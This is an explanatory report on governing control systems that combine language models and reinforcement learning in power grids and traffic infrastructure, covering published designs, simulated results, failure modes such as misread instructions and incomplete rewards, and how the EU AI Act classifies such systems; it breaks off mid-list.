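# Governance of systems that combine language models and reinforcement learning in public infrastructure

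## Language models, reinforcement learning and how they are combined in public infrastructure

Operators of electricity networks, transport systems and public services are beginning to use software that combines two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), language models and reinforcement learning (RL). A language model is a neural network trained on text that reads instructions and data and produces text, plans or commands. In RL, a program learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. In a combined system, both shape decisions. Governing such a system means deciding who may permit its use, who checks it, who monitors it while it runs and who is responsible for the damage when it fails. Few laws name these combinations, and most of the rules that apply to them concern AI in general, software in general, or the service itself, regardless of the technology that controls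 it.

Suppose a grid company uses a language model to help control the voltage on a feeder, a local power line that carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. Rooftop solar panels raise the feeder's voltage at midday, and evening demand lowers it. Each morning, the language model reads the forecast, the maintenance notes and the engineers' instructions and sets goals for a reinforcement learning (RL) controller, which then adjusts the voltage every five minutes. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have published similar designs.

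### What each technique does

A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a voltage-control design in which the prompt describes the network, gives an hourly forecast for the next day and states the operating rules, such as a cap on how often a transformer may change its setting, in ordinary sentences. The prompt also specifies that the answer must be a list of times and settings. Conventional software extracts the list, checks it against the rules and prompts the model again if the list breaks one. The output remains text until another program turns it into a command, so its effect depends largely on what that program will accept.

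Language models are useful for running a power grid because much of the information that governs it exists only as text, such as codes, manuals and notes that a switch is out for repair. They are also slow, and Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, consider them impractical for control loops that need a response in under a second.

*AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the vocabulary of reinforcement learning for power grids, railways and air traffic. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the program receives a number called the reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the program observes to the action it takes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over all the steps, so a good policy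 may include actions that bring a low reward now but lead to higher rewards later.

In the design by Yang and colleagues, the state consists of the measured loads, voltages and solar output at each point of the network, plus the equipment settings that the language model chose the day before. The action is the amount of reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that shifts voltage without doing useful work) that each solar inverter supplies or absorbs. The reward is the average distance from the target voltage, with a minus sign:

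reward = −(1/N) × Σ |Vᵢ − V_target|

N is the number of points on the network and Vᵢ is the voltage at point i. If three points are at 1.02, 0.99 and 1.00 times the target, the reward is −0.01. If every point is at the target, the reward is zero. The formula has no term for wear on the inverters or for which customers get the worst voltage, so training does not reward a policy for taking either into account.

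Developers train controllers in simulation because mistakes made while learning on a live grid would affect customers. Yang and colleagues trained their controller on 1,500 simulated days on the smaller of two test networks before fitting it to the language model's schedules. The resulting policy is a small neural network, so an engineer cannot read its rule directly, as they could with a conventional control program.

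### Four ways to combine them

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies four roles for a language model in reinforcement learning: processing information, designing rewards, making decisions, and generating material such as simulated worlds or explanations. For governance, whether the language model is used during training or during operation matters at least as much as which role it has. If it is used only in training, operators cannot monitor it while the system is running, although it still influences the system's behavior through the learned policy.

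The feeder example belongs to the planner-and-controller type, and so does the work of Yang and colleagues. Their language model schedules the slow mechanical equipment a day ahead: a transformer that may change its setting four times a day, and capacitor banks that staff must switch by hand. The RL controller then sets the inverters every 15 minutes. The tasks are split this way because only rough regional forecasts exist the day before, while exact measurements arrive on the day. The co-authors include engineers from a State Grid company in Zhejiang, China, but they tested the system only in simulation.

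A language model can instead write or adjust the reward. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, did this for a controller that decides how much each power station should generate. Their basic reward covers generation cost and breaches of physical limits. Some of what experienced operators want is hard to put into a formula, so at intervals during training a language model scores the controller's behaviour against written rules, and the training program adds the weighted score to the basic reward. A human expert can correct a doubtful score or rewrite the scoring guide. After training, the RL policy runs without the language model. Wan and colleagues' language model also replaces poor actions in the training record with better ones. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*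 (2026) applies a similar approach to switching decisions on a grid.

In traffic signal control, a language model can explain or check the decisions of an RL controller. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, describe "explainer" designs, in which a language model puts the controller's choices into words, and "assistant" designs, in which the RL controller handles ordinary traffic and the software consults a language model only when something unusual happens, such as a crash. They warn that an explainer's account can differ from the controller's real logic. A safety filter is a separate check that blocks or corrects any proposed action that would break a fixed limit. It applies the same test every time, unlike an assistant, whose opinion may vary. Software can also check a language model's proposals, as in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power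 Grid* (2026), where a language model proposes which lines to disconnect during wildfire shutoffs, in a restricted format that existing grid software can verify before anyone acts.

In the remaining type, a single language model trained by RL both reasons and acts. Traffic-R1, built by Zou and colleagues, is a fairly small model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first rewarded it for matching the signal choices of human traffic experts in 3,000 scenarios, then trained it on a simulated grid of 16 intersections, where the reward depended on queues and waiting times. It outputs a paragraph of reasoning and then a signal phase. A regulator has no separate planner to examine and cannot depend on the written reasoning instead, because rewarding a correct final choice can reinforce faulty steps on the way to it. *ProcessLight* (2026) supervises each reasoning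 step for this reason.

Some systems fall just outside the definition. *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (2026) describes a language model that sends numerical commands to a real generator on a test site. Its developers trained it without RL, using worked examples from operating records and simulators. A bad command from it would raise much the same legal questions as one from a system that meets the definition.

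### Advice, approval and action without approval

Two systems with the same design can be given different amounts of authority. At the lowest level, a system only gives advice, and a person reads the output and takes any action that follows. aLLarMa, an assistant from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, started at this level. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) shows that control-room staff type questions about equipment alarms and receive a table and an explanation.

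In systems that act only after human approval, the software prepares a step and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, illustrates this with eGridGPT, an assistant from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US Department of Energy laboratory. Each proposal in the illustration ends in a yes-or-no prompt. The proposals include re-running a calculation of power flows and redispatching generation, which means changing how much power stations produce. Approving the calculation by mistake wastes some time, but approving the redispatch by mistake alters the grid. The number of human approvals is therefore a poor measure of risk unless one also knows what each approval allows.

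A system that acts without approval sends commands directly to the equipment, and a person can at most watch and intervene. The RL controller on the feeder would have to work this way because it makes 288 decisions a day, too many for an engineer to review individually. People would have to approve something else, such as the goals that the language model sets each morning or the voltage limits in the safety filter. A single system can therefore have some parts that need approval and others that act without it.

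Zou and colleagues describe how Traffic-R1, a language model, is used to control traffic signals. For ordinary days, a separate program forecasts the next day's traffic, the model drafts a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority must approve the plan before it takes effect. During incidents, the model may adjust signals immediately "under expert supervision", which could mean that an expert confirms each change or only watches. Zou and colleagues say that direct, fully online control is infeasible in public infrastructure because of regulatory and safety mandates.

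How much autonomy these systems should have is disputed. Meng, Liu and colleagues, who work at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, take a cautious view. Their paper, *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026), argues that AI agents should not set safety boundaries or make grid-operating decisions independently, and that more autonomy is justified only where people can review the evidence and control the agent's tools. The paper is about software that assists research, so its argument applies to control rooms only by extension.

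### What is in use in late 2026

Most combined systems are still research. Language models on their own have gone further, mainly as advisers.

| System | Technique | What it may do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| aLLarMa, grid alarms | Language model | Advise | Pilot: public test version |
| eGridGPT, grid control rooms | Language model with grid simulation | Advise; propose steps for approval | Research |
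| California ISO outage review | Language-model agents | Advise | Routine operation |
| Planner and reward-adjusting designs for grids | Combined | Act in simulation | Research |
| Traffic-R1, road signals | Combined | Act after approval; adjust under supervision in incidents | Pilot |
| US air-traffic tool | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Early rollout |
| AI4REALNET, including rail | Mainly RL | Act in simulation | Research |

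Anyone can try aLLarMa's test site, although EPRI still labels parts of the tool "early stage". The tool keeps operational data separate from the language model, and companies can run it without an internet connection. In 2026 EPRI added "basic suggested actions", a small step from explaining alarms towards recommending responses.

eGridGPT began as what NLR's *eGridGPT* calls the first research effort to apply language models in the grid control room. It pairs a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which it can test a suggestion. An alarm dashboard from the same programme now runs on local computers, but Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists obstacles to wider use: confidentiality agreements lock up the training data, utilities keep critical systems off the cloud, and a grid obeys physical laws where a language model produces probable answers.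 Kroposki presents full automation of the simulation and the assistant together as a next step. Readers who look up this work may meet unfamiliar wording. US federal documents issued since 29 September 2026 may say "Super Intelligence" where they mean AI, and NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* refers to "generative SI".

The strongest case for routine operation is the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of that state's grid. Owners of power stations and lines ask it for permission to take equipment out of service, and staff must check that the requests do not endanger supply. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported a pilot in July 2025. A year later, Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026) described AI agents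 there as live in production, analysing more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, with human reviewers making the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the product, so the performance figures should be treated with some caution. The agents prepare reviews and raise alerts but do not switch equipment. As their developers describe them, neither these agents nor the two laboratory assistants use RL to choose actions.

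Fixed timing plans remain the most common form of traffic signal control, according to *Chat2SPaT* (2025), and Zou and colleagues call field use of RL rare. Their own system, Traffic-R1, has run at ten intersections in an unnamed Chinese city, on a network serving over 55,000 drivers a day. For six weeks they alternated it weekly with manual control and compared weekday evening peaks. Average queues were about 9 per cent shorter with Traffic-R1, and daily staff time fell from over two hours to over half an hour. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their paper, still describes the system as in production.

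It can still reasonably be called a pilot. Outsiders cannot check results from an unnamed city, and some of the paper's authors work for PCITECH, a company involved in the project. The study compared the system with manual control, so it does not show that the system beats cheaper automatic methods on those streets. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the small scale and the traffic agencies' restrictions kept them from studying how often the model's errors destabilise traffic.

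*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reported in September that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had launched an $875 million effort to make the country's airspace more efficient. The company Air Space Intelligence is building the software (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). By 2 October, a rollout at Washington-area airports had drawn questions from a member of Congress, and a conversation with the FAA's head had partly eased the member's worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Whether the tool contains a language model or RL is unconfirmed, so it would be a mistake to count it as a combined system just because it is called AI.

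The evidence on rail is older. Mussi and colleagues wrote in 2024 for AI4REALNET, a European project whose contributors included staff of the Swiss and German railways. The project planned to train controllers for trains, grids and aircraft in simulators, with human supervision. This research concerns RL much more than language models.

### Who does what

Several bodies would be involved with the feeder. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. It may build on an upstream model, a general-purpose language model from another company. The grid company is the operator, which runs the service, and is called the deployer under EU law when it uses AI. A grid company that builds its own controller is both provider and operator. The sector regulator oversees the electricity industry and may never have dealt with an AI company. An auditor examines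 the system and its records against a stated standard. A court decides disputes, such as a claim by a shop owner whose freezers failed after a voltage surge, or a provider's challenge to a regulator's order.

Approving, auditing and monitoring are different jobs, even where one body does more than one of them. Approval is a decision about whether a system may be used, normally made before use by someone with the power to refuse. An engineer's approval of a single command covers only that command. An audit examines the system at a particular time. The auditor of the feeder might replay a month of decisions and check that every voltage stayed within its limit and that the records name the person who authorised each change. The auditor reports the findings, but often has no power to switch anything off. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and is mostly done by the operator,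 whose staff see the voltages and can take back control. Even good monitoring cannot replace approval and auditing. If the company behind the upstream model releases a new version in its place, the voltages may look normal for weeks while the grid company runs a system that nobody approved.

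## How a combined controller makes a decision, and how it fails

A command that reaches an inverter on the feeder depends on meter readings, what the language model wrote that morning, a learned policy and a safety filter. When a voltage goes out of range, an overseer has to work out which of these was at fault, or whether each worked as intended but the combination failed. This section follows one decision from start to finish to show where faults can enter. The figures in the example are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

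### One decision on the feeder

Before dawn, the language model receives a forecast of strong sun from 11:00 and a maintenance note that a capacitor bank is out of service until 15:00. An engineer also instructs it that the voltage at a hospital must stay at or below 1.03 between 10:00 and 12:00, while staff there test sensitive equipment. Engineers express voltage as a multiple of its nominal value, so 1.03 means 3 per cent above nominal.

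The language model turns this material into a short record in a fixed format: a target of 1.00 for the whole feeder, a ceiling of 1.03 at the hospital from 10:00 to 12:00, and a flag that the capacitor bank is unavailable. Ordinary software can then confirm that the hospital is a real point on the network and that 1.03 lies within the permitted range, but not that the engineer wrote 10:00 to 12:00.

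From then on the RL controller works without the language model. Every five minutes it receives the latest voltages, loads and solar output, along with the morning's goals encoded as numbers. It then sets how much reactive power each solar inverter should absorb or supply.

Physical limits narrow the choice. In the design by Yang and colleagues, an inverter may use for reactive power only a set fraction of the capacity that solar generation leaves free:

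|Q| ≤ k × √(S² − P²)

Q is the reactive power, S is the inverter's rated capacity, P is its present solar output and k is the fraction, which is 0.3 on the smaller of the two networks. At that fraction, an inverter rated at 100 kilovolt-amperes can absorb 18 kilovars (the unit of reactive power) when its panels produce 80 kilowatts, but only about 9 kilovars when they produce 95 kilowatts. The controller therefore has the least room to lower the voltage on a sunny midday, when the voltage is highest.

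Suppose that at 13:00 the voltage at the end of the line is 1.046, and the inverters there together absorb 60 kilovars. The policy proposes cutting this to 20. The safety filter uses a model of the feeder in which each cut of 10 kilovars raises the end-of-line voltage by 0.002, so it predicts a voltage of 1.054, above the fixed limit of 1.05. It replaces the proposal with the nearest one that stays within the limit, 40 kilovars, and the software sends that command to the inverters. Five minutes later, new readings arrive and the cycle starts again.

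The grid company's engineers set the limit of 1.05, and the language model cannot change it. If it could, one misreading by the model might pass through every stage. But the hospital's ceiling of 1.03 is only a goal for the RL controller, so the filter will pass an action that takes the hospital to 1.04.

### Why a limit on the average is not a limit on each step

Designers can also build limits into the training itself. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, write voltage control as a constrained objective:

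maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is a cost for unsafe voltages at that step, and d is the largest total cost the designers accept. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways a run might unfold. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Yang and colleagues set it at 0.9 with 15-minute steps, so a reward three hours ahead counts for 28 per cent of the same reward now.

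During training, the software penalizes violations, raising the penalty while they exceed the allowance and lowering it once they fall. Akter and Nazaripouya prefer this to a fixed penalty, which is hard to set because violations persist if it is too small and the controller becomes overcautious if it is too large.

Neither line of the formula restricts any single step. Suppose the cost is 1 when a decision leads to a voltage violation and 0 otherwise, and the designers accept an average of one violation per 1,000 decisions. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year, so it can cause about 105 violations a year and still satisfy its constraint. They could all come in one hot afternoon and evening, since 105 consecutive five-minute steps last eight and three-quarter hours. A regulator who saw only the value of d would have little idea what it permits,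 because with γ at 0.99, one violation per 1,000 decisions over a long run appears as d = 0.001 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.1.

Designers use averages for a practical reason. According to *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, a learning program that hits a hard limit learns only that its action failed, not how to improve, and this tends to produce timid policies. The paper's method therefore replaces hard limits with a score, averaged over the run, based on the share of network points with bad voltages and the share of overloaded lines.

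The published settings of that method show why an overseer might need to see the code. The penalty for unsafe actions applies only when the predicted safety cost exceeds 1, but the component that predicts this cost can output only values between 0 and 1, so the penalty as published would never apply. The paper describes the penalty as taking effect near the limit, so the code may well differ from the published description.

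### Checking every action

A safety filter applies its limit at every step. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), an RL policy proposes a change to the grid, such as disconnecting a line, and a simulator calculates the load on every line one step later. If any line would exceed its rating, the filter searches a small, prepared set of actions known to relieve overloads. It picks an acceptable one that differs from the proposal in as few switches and settings as possible.

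To make such a prediction, the filter needs a model of the network: which lines and switches are connected, each line's electrical properties, the equipment settings, and the present load and generation at each point. Akter and Nazaripouya preview each proposed action with a full power-flow calculation, which works out the voltages and flows for a given pattern of supply and demand. If the preview shows a violation, a module tries the capacitor bank both on and off, then adjusts the batteries. They use this module during training and call it human guidance, but it is software that imitates an operator.

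Many local networks lack the records such a preview requires. Akter and Nazaripouya themselves note that real distribution networks have few meters and that their connections change often. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) describes a filter that needs no network model. A program learns from past measurements to predict the voltage at every point, and the filter then changes the proposed actions as little as necessary to keep the predicted voltages within limits. The filter can therefore work without the missing records, but it becomes a learned component itself and may predict badly in conditions its measurements never covered.

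In Malik's tests, the filter helped but could not make up for a bad policy. In ordinary conditions on a small simulated grid, where each run could last up to 200 steps, the trained policy lasted 164 steps on average without the filter and 188 with it, so even the filtered policy did not always reach the end. Random actions that passed through the filter lasted only 102 steps. These results are more modest than Malik's description of the filter as enforcing safety regardless of how good the policy is.

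Two features of the design help explain this. The filter looks only one step ahead, so a series of acceptable actions can leave the system with no acceptable action to take next. Its prediction also leaves out disturbances during that step, although Malik's description of the grid includes them. On the feeder, the clouds might clear just after the filter approves 40 kilovars. If the extra sunshine raised the voltage by 0.003, the last customer on the line would receive 1.053, even though the check had worked as designed. Setting the filter's limit slightly below the legal one reduces this risk but blocks some harmless actions.

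An overseer should also ask what the controller does when no proposed action passes the check. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, the fallback is to do nothing. That is sensible when switching is optional, but it leaves an existing overload in place.

### Results on simulated grids

Four studies from 2025 and 2026, all run only in simulation, give a fair picture of what combined systems can do. Yang and colleagues tested voltage control, and Tu and colleagues tested dispatch, the choice of how much each power station generates. Wan and colleagues tested switching, which reroutes power by changing how lines connect, as did *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*. Engineers describe test networks by their number of buses, the points where lines, loads and generators meet.

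| Task and network | Language model's role | Measure | RL without language model | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, 33 buses | Schedules slow equipment a day ahead | Voltage readings outside limits | 3.24% | 0.0026% |
| Voltage, 141 buses | As above | As above | 2.89% | 0.0158% |
| Dispatch, 30 buses | Scores actions during training | Limits broken | 7.41% | 4.26%; with expert correction, 2.53% |
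| Dispatch, 118 buses | As above | As above | 9.61% | 9.33%; with expert correction, 8.29% |
| Switching, 36 buses | Corrects poor actions during training | Time steps with a voltage violation | 7.07% | 1.44% |
| Switching, 118 buses | As above | As above | 4.34% | 1.73% |
| Switching, 36 buses (Wan) | Corrects actions and rewards during training | Survival rate (higher is better) | 78.3% | 92.7% |

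The two percentages measure different things. Yang and colleagues count individual voltage readings, whereas the switching study counts every time step in which at least one bus is outside its limits. On a network of 141 buses, a rate of 0.0158 per cent of readings could mean violations in as many as 2.2 per cent of time steps, if each violation occurred in a different time step. A regulator who compared the two figures directly would think the voltage controller about a hundred times safer than the switching controller, but the real difference might be small, and the switching controller might even be safer.

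The voltage results are still strong. On the 33-bus network, the combined system's rate of bad readings works out to about six in roughly 238,000 over 75 test days. The rate varied greatly from day to day, which suggests that the bad readings were concentrated in a few days.

The comparison with RL alone makes the combination look better than it is, however, because that baseline used RL for the day-ahead schedule as well as for the inverters. It learned the schedule so badly that in some cases it did worse than no control. Yang and colleagues also tested each half of their system separately. On 33 buses, the inverter controller alone, with the slow equipment switched off, kept violations to 0.0365 per cent, so most of the benefit came from RL. On 141 buses, violations were 0.135 per cent with the language model's schedule alone and 1.46 per cent with the inverter controller alone, so the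 language model mattered more there. *Large Language Model as An Operator* (2025) also reports better voltages from a language model's day-ahead schedule on a 141-bus network, without any RL.

The dispatch results are weaker. On the 118-bus network, adding the language model reduced violations by less than a third of a percentage point, well within the variation between test days. Expert correction helped more, though on the 30-bus network it raised generation costs by about 10 per cent compared with the language model alone. Tu and colleagues used a single random seed (the starting point for the random choices in training) and ten test days, so another training run might give noticeably different figures.

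In the switching study, a simpler system corrected RL with a physical rule instead of a language model. On a 36-bus grid, it had overloaded lines in 0.45 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.82 per cent for the combined system. The combined system had fewer voltage violations and kept the grid running for longer. But on a 118-bus grid, the combined system ran for an average of only 357 five-minute steps, about 30 hours of a possible week, before the simulated grid failed. RL alone lasted under eight hours. A low violation rate is weak evidence that a controller works well if it covers only the hours before the grid fails.

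Most of these designs keep the language model out of immediate control because it responds too slowly. The planner that Yang and colleagues use takes minutes to produce a schedule, which is fast enough for a daily task, while their RL controller responds in milliseconds. On the 36-bus switching test, Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone took 3,415 seconds and had a survival rate of 41.7 per cent. Their combined system, which uses GPT-4 only in training, took 39 seconds. The switching study in the table above also drops the language model after training, but its training time grew from about 5 hours to 35.

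The delay comes mainly from the size of the model. *LLMs are Few-Shot Decision-Makers* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a very small network with the architecture of the language model GPT-2 to control the frequency of simulated microgrids, which are local grids that can run independently. The network makes a decision every four seconds and takes less than five milliseconds each time. Despite the paper's title, the network is not a language model in the usual sense. It learns from records of expert RL controllers and reads no text, so it could not take the engineer's instruction about the hospital.

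### Rewards that leave something out

The reward in the voltage study is an average over the whole network, so it can hide a bad voltage at a single point. On a feeder with ten measuring points, the reward is −0.01 if every point is 0.01 away from the target. The reward is also −0.01 if nine points are 0.005 away and the tenth is 0.055 away, even though one customer then has an illegal voltage.

In one experiment on the 141-bus network, Yang and colleagues combined the language model's schedule with an RL controller that had skipped its general training. The average distance from the target fell by about 8 per cent, so control improved by the measure used in the reward, but violations rose from 0.135 to 0.767 per cent of readings.

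Adding more terms to a reward may not cure the problem. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) used several rewards to train a switching controller, without a language model, on a simulated 14-bus grid. With a reward that combined several objectives, the controller kept the grid running for an average of 4,484 of 8,064 steps at best, compared with 7,937 when it was rewarded simply for keeping the grid running. The test also measured how long the grid kept running, which favored the simple reward, so the result does not show that the second controller would be better at everything a grid company cares about. Still, the choice of reward can matter enough for an overseer to ask who made it and what they tried first.

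### Parts that work separately but not together

The closest evidence of a bad fit between the language model and the RL controller also comes from the controller that skipped its general training. Normally, the controller first trains on random settings of the transformer and capacitors before adapting to the language model's schedules. Without that first stage, violations on the 33-bus network rose from 0.0026 to 1.26 per cent, although the language model was the same. The controller also had far less training overall, so the test cannot show whether the rise came from poor fit or too little training.

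In the switching study, a cleaner example, researchers replaced the RL component of Wan and colleagues' method with one that accounts for safety costs. On a 118-bus network, overloads and voltage violations both fell by roughly half. On a 36-bus network, both increased, with voltage violations rising from 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of time steps. The researchers suggest that the new component penalised some actions too heavily on the smaller network. Testing the parts separately would not have revealed either result.

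The results also depended on how often the language model corrected the controller. They were best with one correction every 200 training steps. More frequent corrections made learning unstable, even though a simulator had checked each correction before the controller learned from it.

Such a problem could develop on the feeder without any obvious fault. In a hypothetical example, the language model might schedule fewer transformer changes after a week of steady voltages. If the voltages were steady only because the inverters were working close to their limits, the new schedule would leave no reserve for the next sunny day. Yang and colleagues reduce the risk in their design by freezing the language model's store of past days while the system is running.

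### Conditions unlike training

RL controllers can fail quickly when the grid changes. When Malik removed a transmission line from the small simulated grid, the unfiltered policy failed within 50 steps on average, compared with 164 in ordinary conditions. Adding the filter helped, but it frequently had to override the policy. A rising number of overrides is therefore a useful warning for the feeder's operator, because the policy may have become unsuitable well before any customer notices.

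The microgrid controller had a milder version of the problem. Yang and colleagues trained it on eight simulated microgrids and found no frequency violations in seven of them, but some in the eighth, whose low inertia makes its frequency change quickly when supply and demand differ. In a ninth microgrid, not used in training, the average frequency error was larger than in any of the eight. Two hours of records from an expert controller on that grid were enough to improve performance there substantially.

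Both results come from simulation, and neither system uses a language model that reads text. They still apply to the feeder because its RL controller would have the same weakness. A new bus charging depot, or a temporary connection to a different substation, could create loads and voltages that the training simulator never produced. A language model might read about the depot in a planning document and mention it in the morning's record, but the policy can use that information only if its training included something similar.

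### Misread instructions and invented facts

Suppose the language model writes that the hospital's ceiling applies from 12:00 to 14:00, but the engineer asked for 10:00 to 12:00. The record has the correct format and valid times. Every later stage then works correctly, but on the basis of a wrong instruction. At 11:00 the RL controller lets the hospital's voltage rise to 1.04, and the filter passes the action because the voltage is below 1.05.

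Some argue that a combined grid controller could dangerously misread an instruction, but this has not yet been shown, and no one knows how often it would happen. Yang and colleagues give the ability to follow engineers' instructions as one reason for using a language model, but their tests measure voltages, not how accurately the model reads an unusual request.

There is better evidence that an answer in the right format can still be a bad one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, a language model with no special training proposed which extra lines to disconnect during wildfire shutoffs. In half of the simulated scenarios, the power-flow calculation could not find a workable state for the grid under the model's plan. Training the model on worked examples cut this failure rate to less than 10 per cent. A small conventional neural network, trained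 on the same examples, failed least often.

A language model can also state something that appears in none of its sources. On the feeder, it might record a second capacitor bank as out of service when no note mentions one. The RL controller would then leave working equipment unused. Since an invented restriction usually makes the system more cautious, the voltages might stay within limits for weeks while the inverters did extra work and the feeder had less in reserve for difficult conditions. A format check would miss this error, but checking each restriction against the company's outage records would catch it.

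Tu and colleagues found something similar during training. Their language model sometimes underestimated how serious a violation was, which they attribute to hallucination, the tendency of such models to produce false statements. The mistaken scores became part of the reward, and violations rose again after periods of improvement. Expert correction kept violations lower in the later stages. But the software requested expert review only when violations were severe or repeated, when scores stayed low, or when a score clearly disagreed with the physical result, so a subtler mistake could have affected the policy without being corrected.

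This is evidence that a language model's false judgement can influence a controller through its reward. None of these experiments tested whether an invented fact can influence a working controller by reaching it as a constraint.

### Explanations that do not match the cause

After an incident, an investigator may ask the language model why the feeder's controller acted as it did. The RL policy is a separate network, and the language model has no access to its internal calculations. It can only infer a plausible reason from the readings and the action, much as an outside engineer would. The explanation may sound convincing even if it cites high solar output when the policy was responding to a faulty meter.

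An explanation needs testing even when the model giving it also chose the action. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* gives an example in which the language model identifies three overloaded lines in one corridor, the worst at 143 per cent of its rating, and proposes two switching changes to redirect the power. In simulation, the changes earned a higher reward than the RL policy's original choice. This result is good evidence for the action, but the model might have proposed the same changes for a reason other than the one it gave.

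One way to test a model's explanation is to change the stated cause and leave everything else the same. If the stated cause is the overloaded corridor, a tester can reduce the load on those lines in the input and see whether the model still proposes the same switches. The study did not do this, so although there is good reason to worry that grid controllers' explanations may not match the actual causes, the rate of mismatch remains unmeasured. For the feeder, an investigator would do better to start from the stored readings, the morning's record, the policy's proposal and the filter's correction than from the language model's account. If the grid company relied on that account alone, it might retrain the policy when the real fault was a broken meter.

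## Which infrastructure systems EU law treats as high-risk

An investigator can work out what went wrong on the feeder only if someone kept the meter readings, the morning's record and the filter's corrections. In the EU, the duty to keep such records, like most AI-specific duties, will depend on whether the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies the controller as high-risk. The Act has no category for a language model combined with RL, so classification depends on what the system is for and what happens when it fails.

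An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product. Rail and aviation systems can qualify under this rule. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

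### The definition of a safety component

A component meets the Act's definition if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The wording on failure has been in the Act since 2024, as shown by the old and new texts printed together in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a definition of a safety function. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property.

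The provider determines a system's intended purpose through the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that describes its voltage controller only as a way to cut energy losses can therefore argue that the controller has no safety function, but this does not help the company if a failure of the controller would be dangerous.

The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which concern optimisation. Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, convenience and the like. Under Article 6(1b), such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The legislators wanted a narrower category because, according to the preamble, the old definition risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified.

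The definition refers to the health and safety of "persons or property", while Article 6(1b) refers only to "health and safety". This difference could cause disputes over whether Article 6(1b) applies when, for example, a faulty optimiser ruins a shop's freezers but puts nobody at risk.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have adopted one by early December 2026. The draft predates the amendment by about two months, so it interprets the earlier definition.

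Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to follow the guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act Draft Commission Guidelines Classification High Risk AI Systems* points out.

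The infrastructure chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds the condition that the system's user must be a critical entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The Act takes only its definition of critical infrastructure from that directive. This definition covers assets, networks and systems necessary for an essential service, without reference to whether a government has designated their owner.

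Under this condition, if a government has designated one grid company but not its smaller neighbour, the same controller would be high-risk at the first company and not at the second. The provider may not know which companies are designated, since designations can be confidential. The Commission answers that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a designated company can demand compliance in its purchasing terms without saying why. That may work for large buyers, but it leaves customers of the smaller company with less protection from the same fault.

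The draft then limits safety components in infrastructure to AI that performs at least one of six functions:

- monitoring for situations that may directly lead to physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in the equipment;
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglect could directly endanger the infrastructure and people;
- preventing harm, for example by stopping operations from starting when something is abnormal;
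- controlling or limiting harm, by adjusting how the infrastructure behaves;
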